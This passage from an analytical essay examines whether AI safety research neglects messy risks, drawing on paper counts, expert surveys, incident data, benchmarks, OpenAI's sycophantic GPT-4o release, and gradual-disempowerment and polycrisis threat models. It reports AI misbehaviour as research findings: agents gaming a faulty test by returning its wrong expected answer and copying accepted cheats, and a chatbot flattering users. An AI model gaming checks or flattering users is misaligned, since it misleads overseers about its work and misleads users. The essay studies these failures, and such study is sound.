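The result could also be too high. Carlsmith says that his story feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this kind tend to be wrong in ways their authors didn't consider. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. A moderate figure such as 40% can seem cautious even when the right figure for a step is 4%, and that single mistake would make the total ten times too large.

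A direct guess would not necessarily be better. Someone who simply says "5%" may be relying on just as many steps without noticing them, and nobody else can tell what those steps are. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* could list gaps in a simpler version of the argument because it first wrote that argument out. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims about situational awareness, power-seeking and disempowerment to Carlsmith's steps, so readers can see which step each claim concerns.

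Readers can also use the chain to trace a disagreement to one number. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's arguments that even badly aligned systems would rarely seek power on a large scale might lower step 4 from 65% to 10%, which would reduce the product to 0.8%. If she also feared a shock that made many systems fail together, she would have to add that danger separately, because no change to the six numbers could represent it.

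## What AI safety research studies and what goes wrong

Most AI safety researchers run experiments on language models, and few prove theorems about rational agents or estimate the chance of a takeover. A test of premise 1, that the scenarios researchers analyse depend partly on what is easy to analyse, should therefore compare their ordinary published work with the dangers experts worry about and the harms AI has already caused.

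### Sorting 69,290 papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking the number of ethics papers.

They mainly asked whether this growing field addresses harm to Black people, and concluded that it doesn't. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names a Black community. Their data also show what the field does study.

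A language model from the company DeepSeek classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It classified 3,172 papers as safety. A second DeepSeek model kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was the main goal or a joint main goal, and assigned each one a main topic. The table shows the largest topics and some of the smallest.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
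|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how rational agents behave) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Safety among many agents | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (containing a system that may be hostile) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | under 0.1% |

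The last four topics, which Silva and Oduro treat as the catastrophic risks, make up 1.3% of the papers, while the first three make up 72%.

Giving each paper a single main topic understates how much research is relevant to the topics in the bottom rows. A paper that attacks a chatbot to see whether it will help with a bioweapon would probably count as red-teaming, and many interpretability researchers hope to catch a scheming model. The 1.3% includes only papers directly about a catastrophic danger, not other work that might help prevent one.

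Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running a model from a different family on samples of the papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the models was 0.83 on a paper's broad topic but only 0.46 on whether safety was central enough for the paper to count. The split between topics is therefore more trustworthy than the total of 2,182 papers.

The total also depends on a narrow definition of safety, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers is classed as reliability, and work on social bias in language models is usually classed as ethics. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used a broader definition in another count. The newer data includes 1,882 of the papers they classed as safety, but Silva and Oduro put only 27% of these in that category. Adding the rest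 would make the field look larger, but it would probably shrink the share on catastrophic risk, since few papers about image classifiers concern weapons or takeover.

### What the conferences miss

The count excludes preprints, journals, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for new datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). These exclusions matter most for the catastrophic topics, because companies describe many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in reports released with new models, and researchers who design such a test may submit it to a benchmark track. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI wouldn't count either.

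The count is stronger evidence that research is concentrated on a few topics than that catastrophic risk is barely studied, because missing papers would change the second finding more easily. If the count left out about 210 papers on the four catastrophic topics and no others, the true share of those topics would be 10%. The three largest topics would fall below half of the total only if the count left out about 980 papers on other subjects.

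Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of these papers at the conferences went from about six to about eight. Their share fell because the rest of the field grew, so the drop is not evidence of the move away from hard theory that John Wentworth describes.

Most of the newcomers work on language models. Research on attacking, defending and constraining AI systems grew from 18% of safety papers to 60% over the same period, as companies released chatbots that anyone could test. Premise 1 predicts a surge of work after a new object of study appears. But chatbots also changed people's views of the danger, so researchers may have moved to the subject because it had become more urgent.

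The papers' methods support premise 1 somewhat better. Almost all the safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, or about 17, draw on systems in use, and 0.4% audit one. A program can score a model's answers thousands of times in the time it takes to arrange one hospital visit. But these figures may partly reflect where researchers publish, because machine learning conferences tend to attract papers with numerical results, and someone who had studied a hospital might have published in a medical journal.

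### Systems in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for work on what happens after release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to risky settings, such as medicine and finance, and to risks such as misinformation, persuasion and breach of copyright. About 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched.

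These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety. The search was also crude. Its terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only doctors and patients. It also caught papers that have little to do with risk, since only 18% of the finance papers concerned safety or reliability.

Some of the most personal risks got very little attention. Strauss and colleagues, who divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, found the equivalent of 22 papers out of about 5,100 on flattery, persuasion, addictive design or reward hacking (a system exploiting flaws in how people score it). None dealt with people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them.

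They suggest several reasons. Companies gain little by publicising harm from their own products, and outside researchers can't see the records of how people use those products. They also think worry about extinction directs attention to the model and away from its users. Of these reasons, only the lack of access to records makes the subject harder to study, so only that one supports premise 1.

Strauss and colleagues blame a preoccupation with catastrophe, while Silva and Oduro found almost no papers on it. They disagree mainly about how to interpret the same kind of work. Someone worried about patients would count a paper that trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests as research on catastrophe, but someone worried about AI takeover would consider it routine engineering. Little of this research deals directly with either concern. Only 11% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* have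 even one sentence in the abstract that mentions harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

### What specialists would fund

Concentration is a problem only if researchers neglect subjects that deserve more work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so, on two scales from 1 to 5:

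- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. The areas near the top included tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability), tests for deception and scheming (4.75 and 4.25), and the monitoring of AI agents (4.67 and 4.22). Research on interactions among many agents also scored consistently well. Silva and Oduro found hardly any conference papers on these subjects.

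If the specialists are right that these subjects are tractable as well as important, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Some of the work may appear only in company reports, and researchers have good reason to keep results about weapons secret.

Another part of the survey fits premise 1 better. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. One was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary researcher Alice abandons after a few months. Others involved securing AI systems against theft and sabotage, which would need larger budgets and more time.

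The ranking favors tractable work. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one that scores 3.5 on both gets 12.25. That may suit a funder with $10 million to spend in two years, but it means the top-ranked areas aren't necessarily the greatest dangers.

The scores also depend heavily on individual ratings, because only three or four people rated most of the leading areas. If one of the three people who scored the importance of weapons tests had given a 3 instead of a 5, the average would have fallen from 4.67 to 4. The survey deliberately left out governance and social research, and it dropped areas with fewer than three ratings. Since most of the people invited had written well-known papers on the listed areas, a danger that nobody specialises in had little chance of scoring well.

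Estimating how dangerous each risk is, separately from how much it is studied, would give a better comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how severe 272 experts thought the harm from 24 kinds of risk might be over five years. Six of those risks were social, economic or environmental. Researchers could compare such estimates with the number of papers on each risk, although five years is too short for some slow harms to appear.

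Surveys of particular catastrophe scenarios are rarer. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers in 2021 to compare the likelihood of several existential risk scenarios, but that was before ChatGPT was released. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), data is still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. That survey also found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Their unfamiliarity with the arguments may be a cause of their lower concern or a result of it.

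### Named risks and reported incidents

Records of actual harm are a useful check on what experts think matters. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared harms in the AI Incident Database with the risks that developers and researchers name. The database held 869 incidents, drawn from news reports. They took researchers' views from the MIT Risk Repository, a list of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

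Developers' views came from model cards, the descriptions that people post with AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 460,000 cards, only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, in most cases because the developer had left the template unfilled.

When developers did name risks, 44% concerned discrimination and toxic content and 37% concerned technical failures and limits. These categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. The other categories show larger mismatches:

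| Category | Named by developers | Named by researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

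The evidence is strong for developers but weaker for researchers, because people sorted the researchers' risks into categories while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the language model on the researchers' list, it put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use although people had placed them elsewhere. Errors like these could add about three percentage points to a category, and the gap between the researchers' list and the incidents is only five points.

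The shares also measure different things. A framework may list fraud once, however common fraud is, but the database gains an entry for every new scam that contributors submit and editors accept. Each entry has equal weight in the comparison, so a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll.

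The database is also subject to the streetlight effect, because it includes only harms that someone has reported. A deepfake scam has a victim, a date and a video, but if accountants slowly forget how to check a balance sheet without AI, there may never be a specific event to report. Rao and colleagues accept that news reports may be biased, and they regard researchers' interest in slow social harms as foresight. The 18% in the table is therefore poor evidence that researchers worry too much about such harms.

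A short record can easily miss rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. Cases of AI pursuing its own goals make up less than 1% of the incidents, but we can infer little from that about the chance of a takeover by more capable systems.

### What the benchmarks cover

Developers need to find dangers before they reach the news, and to do this they often rely on benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with a European Union code of practice, which lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should examine. A language model sorted all 194,955 questions. More than 100,000 touched on a model's tendency to invent facts, but only 31 concerned cyberattacks and 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.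 None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues counted 88,648 of its questions as tests for invented facts, since a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. They counted 813 questions under misalignment, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories.

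They chose the benchmarks mainly from those that companies cite in public, and acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests. But when they reviewed company documents, they found OpenAI and Anthropic using a test called SecureBio, which isn't among the six. General knowledge exams don't detect a system escaping human control, which is unsurprising because they weren't designed to. This limitation becomes dangerous when a company offers a high exam score as evidence that its model is safe.

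More suitable tests exist. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 19 public benchmarks on the four main risks in the same EU code: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from these benchmarks. As of 2026, then, loss of control has public tests, although the coverage is uneven. Even complete coverage of the code's four categories could miss a danger that doesn't fit them, such as people losing influence to systems that work as intended.

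Emmerson and colleagues also reworded the requests and placed them in simulated workplaces. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that seems fairly safe on average can therefore still fail badly when someone phrases a request differently.

They published the results on a website and asked 21 people to explore it. Twenty reported understanding what the scores meant, but only ten reported understanding what the scores did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and participants judged their own understanding, but the result suggests how premise 3, that people treat what researchers have analysed as most of the risk, could hold even when researchers clearly state the limits of their work.

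### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI made a similar mistake with its own test results in April 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

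By Sunday the company understood the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from training. OpenAI rewards a model for answers that do well on several signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

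Before the release, the model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some said this one "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good scores against an unexplained impression. It went with the scores, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

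This is a clear case of premise 3, because OpenAI treated good results on what it had measured as sufficient reason to release the model. The A/B test was worse than uninformative, since it measured how pleased users were, which the model's flattery could increase.

The case gives less support to premise 1. Sycophancy was not especially hard to study, and Strauss and colleagues list several earlier papers on it, including one that found that people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes choose convincing flattery over a correct answer. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was researching emotional reliance, but it hadn't made that work part of its release process. More papers on sycophancy would not have prevented the failure unless someone had turned them into a release test.

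OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the scores look good. The tests should catch a repeat of this failure, and staff acting on a hunch might catch one that nobody has thought to test for. The weight their hunches deserve depends on how often they are wrong. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about a version that turned out fine. If testers object to every harmful update but also to half of the harmless ones, an objection only doubles the odds that an update is harmful.

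## Gradual disempowerment and failures among many agents: neglected because they are messy?

Critics of AI risk research often say that researchers neglect some dangers because they are messy, and give as examples failures among many AI systems and the slow loss of people's influence over society. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but nobody could restore a society that way after people had spent decades losing their influence over it. Both dangers are useful for testing premise 2, that the ease of studying a danger is a poor guide to how serious it is. The premise gains support if these dangers are serious, and loses some if they get little attention mainly because they are unlikely.

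### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument for gradual disempowerment in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
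4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to meet even their basic needs.

None of these steps requires an AI system to disobey anyone or to seek power.

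The second step is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues think a society's need for people does more to steer it than visible actions such as voting, strikes and boycotts. In the US, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because an employer wants her labour. If AI does the same work for less, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. Companies and students will also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which will speed up the change.

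Ideas and customs have also depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the harm so far is small.

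Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with autonomous weapons wouldn't need their consent.

The outcome needn't look like a disaster. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

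### Where a model of one system goes wrong

An economist might answer that governments can tax the owners of AI, which solves the problem in a model with a fixed tax rate. Suppose automation cuts wages from 60% of national income to 10%, and the government taxes the other 90% at a rate of 60% and gives the revenue to workers. They now receive 10 + 54 = 64% of national income, slightly more than before.

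But 54 of those 64 points now depend on a political decision, and the government gets nearly all its revenue from AI companies. If the companies persuade it to cut the rate to 20%, workers receive only 28%. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic remedy works only if the state keeps serving people's interests. They see the same difficulty with other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control leaves the state more exposed to any changes in the culture.

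The paper argues that states, markets and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones, although people usually expect them to keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

A small calculation shows how much depends on these links. Suppose, as if influence had a unit, that automation directly costs people 10% of their influence over each of the three systems. Suppose also that any loss in one system causes a further loss, k times as large, in each of the other two. The final loss in each system, L, is then:

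L = 10 + 2kL, so L = 10 / (1 − 2k)

| Strength of each link (k) | Final loss of influence in each system |
|---|---|
| −0.2 (the other systems compensate) | 7% |
| 0 (no links) | 10% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 100% |

Someone who studies the economy while holding the state and culture fixed will find a 10% loss in every row. Three specialists could each analyze their own system correctly in this way, and all would miss the collapse in the last row.

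Nobody has measured k, or even shown that it is positive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will make the links harmful. Jan Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance, which amounts to saying that some links are negative. Jedlička also points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the direct loss might stop at 10% or never reach it.

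### Harms that make one another worse

Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) starts from familiar harms, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The threat model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms of this kind, together they will do much more damage than they would separately, and the total could be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study.

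The second claim is the important one, and Bales supports it by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Responding to repeated attacks uses up money and staff. Wealthy people can shelter from the damage, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

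Suppose a country's emergency services can handle 100 units of work a week, and that a cyberattack and a disease outbreak would each require 60. The services could handle either one alone, but if both happened in the same week, 20 units of work would go undone. An analyst who assessed them one at a time would report no unmet need.

Bales acknowledges that interactions between harms can also help, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. That is a sensible way to build a threat model, but the paper therefore gives no basis for estimating how often harms would compound.

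The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive risks, which come from one abrupt event, and accumulative ones, which build up through smaller disruptions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and years of deepfakes have destroyed trust in public information. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that might once have cooperated drift into wars.

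| Scenario | What starts it | How the harm grows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | One superintelligent system with a harmful goal | It gains resources faster than people can react | Extinction or an abrupt, permanent loss of control |
| Accumulative | Many separate AI harms | Each leaves society less able to recover | A fairly small shock causes collapse |
| Polycrisis | Many separate AI harms | Each makes the others harder to deal with | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many AI systems, or takeover |
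| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people because it is cheaper or better | Economies, cultures and states need people less | People permanently lose influence, perhaps amid great wealth |

The last two columns matter for monitoring. Someone watching for blackouts and market crashes might see an accumulative collapse coming but could miss gradual disempowerment, because the economy may be growing quickly while it happens.

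Messy processes can also make a clean scenario more likely. Bales argues that a takeover would be easier in a society that had already handed many decisions to AI and could no longer coordinate a response. Suppose a polycrisis has a 30% chance of happening, and the chance of takeover is 15% in a polycrisis and 5% in a stable society. The overall chance of takeover is then 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. A researcher who cares only about takeover would underestimate its chance by three percentage points if they modeled it in a stable society.

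### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Nobody can run an experiment on a whole society, but researchers can compare groups of AI agents with agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) reports 17 such experiments, each with its design and predictions set down in a written protocol before it was run. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

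Each agent got a programming problem with several tests. One test had a wrong answer built in, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. It could also cheat, for example by making its program return the wrong answer built into the test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file showing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Differences between problems can't explain most of this effect. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely,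 but 81 of 84 agents also copied an accepted cheat that Vaid had planted in the file.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. These agents could still see code in the file that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

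Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

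Part of the difference between teams and lone agents came from the instructions rather than from teammates. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A test of single agents could have found this problem if it had used the instructions that agents get in practice.

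The experiments have other limits. Fourteen of the 17 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 80% of the agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also varied by model. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 86% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so testing it alone gave the right answer, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

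Researchers have found similar differences in other tasks. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that language models playing a simple coordination game can develop group biases that the individual models don't have. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how a model's chance of adopting an opinion depended on how many others held it, in groups of 20 to 500 models. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the model's own bias tended to shrink.

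These results support premise 2 on a small scale, because the easiest test, one agent alone, often underestimated cheating. But they weaken the idea that failures among many agents are too messy to study. Vaid's experiments needed little more than a shared file and a fixed set of problems. In the coordination game, groups above a certain size were predictable enough for a simple mathematical model to describe. A society is much harder to study because people can change the rules as well as their own behaviour.

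### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

Some readers of the gradual disempowerment paper gave it less attention because they didn't believe its conclusion. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-enabled coups, spent a couple of days on it and wrote rough notes. He agreed that human labour has limited how harmful a culture can become, and that AI might remove this limit. But he thought the paper had shown how power could become concentrated among a few people, not how everyone could lose it.

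Davidson's main point is that if wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners will be people unless AI systems can hold property. Owners would still have money to spend on culture, and leaders would still control the main AI companies and countries. If alignment were solved, those leaders could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power. Davidson thought the few dozen people involved would then find a way to cooperate. He guessed that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

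Another reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the waste. This reader wanted a story, even a caricatured one, in which every step was plausible and AI systems, rather than dictators or shareholders, ended up in control.

One of the paper's authors, speaking only for himself, replied that owning something is different from controlling it. He had little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, and he thought that many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in their own companies. An executive who sees that her company is doing harm can close a department, but if competition forces every company to do the same thing, closing it doesn't stop the harm. AI systems might never gain legal rights and still make most decisions, because companies that checked each decision would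 fall behind. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which was very wealthy when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The example of the aristocracy is of limited help because its power went to other people. The authors' replies make it plausible that most people, including many owners, would lose influence, but they don't explain how the last few powerful people would lose theirs. Davidson has the better argument on that point, at least if alignment is solved. He finds the scenario more convincing if AI systems are somewhat misaligned. He imagines about 20 competing AI companies whose customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones and gradually adopt beliefs that justify letting AI use resources for its own purposes.

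This disagreement affects the remedies more than the seriousness of the danger. If a few people take everything, the remedy is to limit what owners and governments may do with AI, but limits on owners won't be enough if nobody is in control. Bales counts extreme concentration of power as a possible existential catastrophe in its own right, since a permanent dictatorship could destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

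It also explains some of the spread in probability estimates. One commenter gave about a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. Someone who put concentration of power at 36% and total disempowerment at a tenth of that could accept both this figure and Davidson's ratio. Other differences reflect real disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

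People also doubt that slow harms can be existential. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

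### Can a slow problem wait?

Davidson also argued that even people who take gradual disempowerment seriously could leave it until later. By the time a takeover or coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop it. A slow process would give people time to watch it, understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of much better AI. And if everyone were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to act.

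According to the paper, the process may weaken whatever people would use to stop it. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 points and falls by five points a year. A reform that would stop the decline takes four years to pass, and people need at least 50 points to pass it. They have to begin by year six, when they still have 70 points and may not feel that anything is wrong. If they begin in year eight, they will have only 40 points when the reform is ready, too few to pass it.

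Early signs could also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic projection in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. Someone who waited for wages to fall before taking the danger seriously would first see them rise for years. The projection shows that a slow process can have visible effects that appear late and suddenly, but it doesn't show that real wages will follow this path.

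Davidson's argument works best for changes that people can reverse. A company that lets AI screen job applications can go back to human recruiters next year. The argument works less well for a government that has replaced most of its soldiers with AI, or for research that takes a long time to produce anything useful. If a reliable measure of human influence needs ten years of data, researchers who wait until the problem is obvious will have no earlier figures for comparison.

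### Novelty, definitions and difficulty

The idea of gradual disempowerment is older than its name. In their January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues trace similar concerns back to 2002, when Nick Bostrom described a future in which evolutionary pressures erode humanity's potential or its core values. In 2019, Paul Christiano warned of a slow catastrophe driven by machines that pursue whatever people can measure. Novelty may explain why few people had studied the 2025 version by the end of that year, but not why the earlier versions attracted less work than sudden takeover.

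Definitions may have contributed to the neglect. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". A researcher who adopts that definition excludes accumulative risks before asking how likely or tractable they are.

There is direct evidence that difficulty matters too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) says that how human and AI culture shape each other is understudied, and suggests that the results can't be predicted straightforwardly. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her accumulative model is too complex to use. She replies that its complexity makes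 it more realistic, and that officials could monitor critical thresholds. But she leaves finding those thresholds to other work, so the objection stands for now.

The critics were unconvinced partly because they saw no concrete mechanism for gradual disempowerment. Asking for one is reasonable, but it is easier to provide for a scenario with one agent and one goal. People also don't always ask for one, since arguments for sudden takeover often leave out the physical steps. Some of the low estimates for gradual disempowerment may therefore reflect how hard it is to describe, though a scenario that nobody can describe in detail may also be wrong.

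### What the new models leave out

Researchers have begun to make the scenario more tractable, usually by studying one part of it. Chin scores gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents, but describes it as a single chain in which AI becomes capable, businesses adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. This version is easy to check and gives officials an obvious place to intervene. It also leaves out the state and culture, so it cannot represent a society where everyone is fed but has no say in how it is run.

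*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) reduces the problem to one person and one AI adviser. Its index is the value the person could have secured at the start without the adviser, minus the value she can expect while relying on it, both judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 80 alone and now expects 65, the index is 15. The paper leaves for future work the possibility that the adviser changes her goals, which is a large part of Kulveit and colleagues' concern about culture.

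For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: how much of a society's culture people produce, how much they select, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with a human baseline. Each part can be measured in principle, but the choices are debatable. A human editor counts as exercising meaningful oversight only if she overrules the algorithm often enough, so an editor who accepts its choices for good reasons might not count. A large volume of AI propaganda in many languages and styles could also receive the maximum score for diversity.

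*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models feedback between people's thinking, the data they produce and the quality of the AI models trained on that data. In its equations, dependence on AI helps up to a threshold and causes decline beyond it. The paper also makes testable predictions, such as that people will use a smaller variety of words as they rely more on AI. But its simulation assumes simple proportional relationships, so it can't establish that the real world has such a threshold, and it leaves out jobs and governments.

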